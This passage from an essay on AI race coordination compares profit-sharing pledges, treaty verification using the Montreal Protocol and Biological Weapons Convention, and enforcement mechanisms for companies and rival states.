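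A company that already knows it is ahead can still have reason to sign the clause. If a leader would otherwise choose a safety of 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, pledging 62.5% of the prize lets it reach full safety and raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway gains nothing by signing.

This result depends on two conditions. The model's clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single newcomer could block it. The winner must also keep its promise, although by then it might be powerful enough to ignore a court. A company can also drop a promise much earlier, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor's profits came near it.

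Companies could make sharing harder to undo by owning stakes in each other, although regulators might object. Alternatively, a government could tax very large profits, which would also cover newcomers.

States could share money, medicines and access to AI systems fairly easily. They would find it much harder to share military power, which they most fear losing. If a government expects a rival to use AI to dominate it, a share of the profits will hardly reduce its hostility. A deal would have to give both sides some control over the most powerful systems as well as a share of the profits.

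### Two treaties

The Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention show what verification and incentives can do for an agreement between states.

The Montreal Protocol covers an industry, and its members report how much of each banned chemical they make and use. Scientists can check the total by measuring how much is in the air. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for replacements. Large producers such as DuPont expected to sell the replacements, so they lost little by complying. Every country in the United Nations has joined.

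Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. Monitoring detected the cheating, but only after about six years, which may be longer than the whole AI race.

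The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to set it up, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could detect cheating.

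| | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect a violation? | Yes, in the air, though slowly | Rarely, because a weapons laboratory can look like a medical one |
| What does a cheat gain? | Modest profits | A secret weapon |
| What happens to a violator or a country that stays out? | Trade restrictions or loss of aid | Members can complain to the Security Council, where the major powers have vetoes |
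| Does compliance have its own rewards? | Yes, through replacements and aid | Few |

Large AI data centres and chip factories resemble chemical plants, because there are few of them and outsiders can find them. Research on new AI methods is more like biology, because a small group can do it in an ordinary building. If dangerous systems come to need fewer chips, verifying an AI agreement will become less like measuring CFCs and more like looking for a hidden laboratory. AI also differs from CFCs because cheating on an agreement could let the cheater dominate the world, which secretly making CFC-11 could never have done.

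So far the American and Chinese governments have mostly made promises of the second kind. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Inspecting data centres would bring an AI agreement closer to the Montreal model, for as long as AI depends on centres large enough to inspect.

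### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | Supporting evidence | Fit for companies under one government | Fit for rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | Strong in experiments when players catch cheating quickly and no round is clearly the last | Good, until one company nears a decisive lead | Moderate at first and poor near the end, because secret projects are hard to detect |
| Visible conduct | Good for showing safety work. Showing capability can raise or lower risk. | Good, if inspectors work inside the companies | Moderate for large declared data centres, poor for small sites and research |
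| Conditional commitments | Strong in experiments when somebody enforces the condition | Moderate. Competition law gets in the way, and companies can rewrite their promises. | Moderate. Treaties often use them, but each side must be able to check the other. |
| Sanctions by rivals | Mixed in experiments. Models favour them when the risk is clearly high. | Poor, since companies have few legal ways to punish each other | Powerful but risky, because the target may retaliate |
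| Central enforcer | Strong when the rules bind everyone and the enforcer is accurate | Best of the six, if the government is willing | Poor. Control of the chip supply is a partial and one-sided substitute. |
| Shared prize | Promising in models, with some support from contest experiments | Good if a law or tax secures it, weak as a voluntary promise | Moderate for money and medicine, poor for military power |
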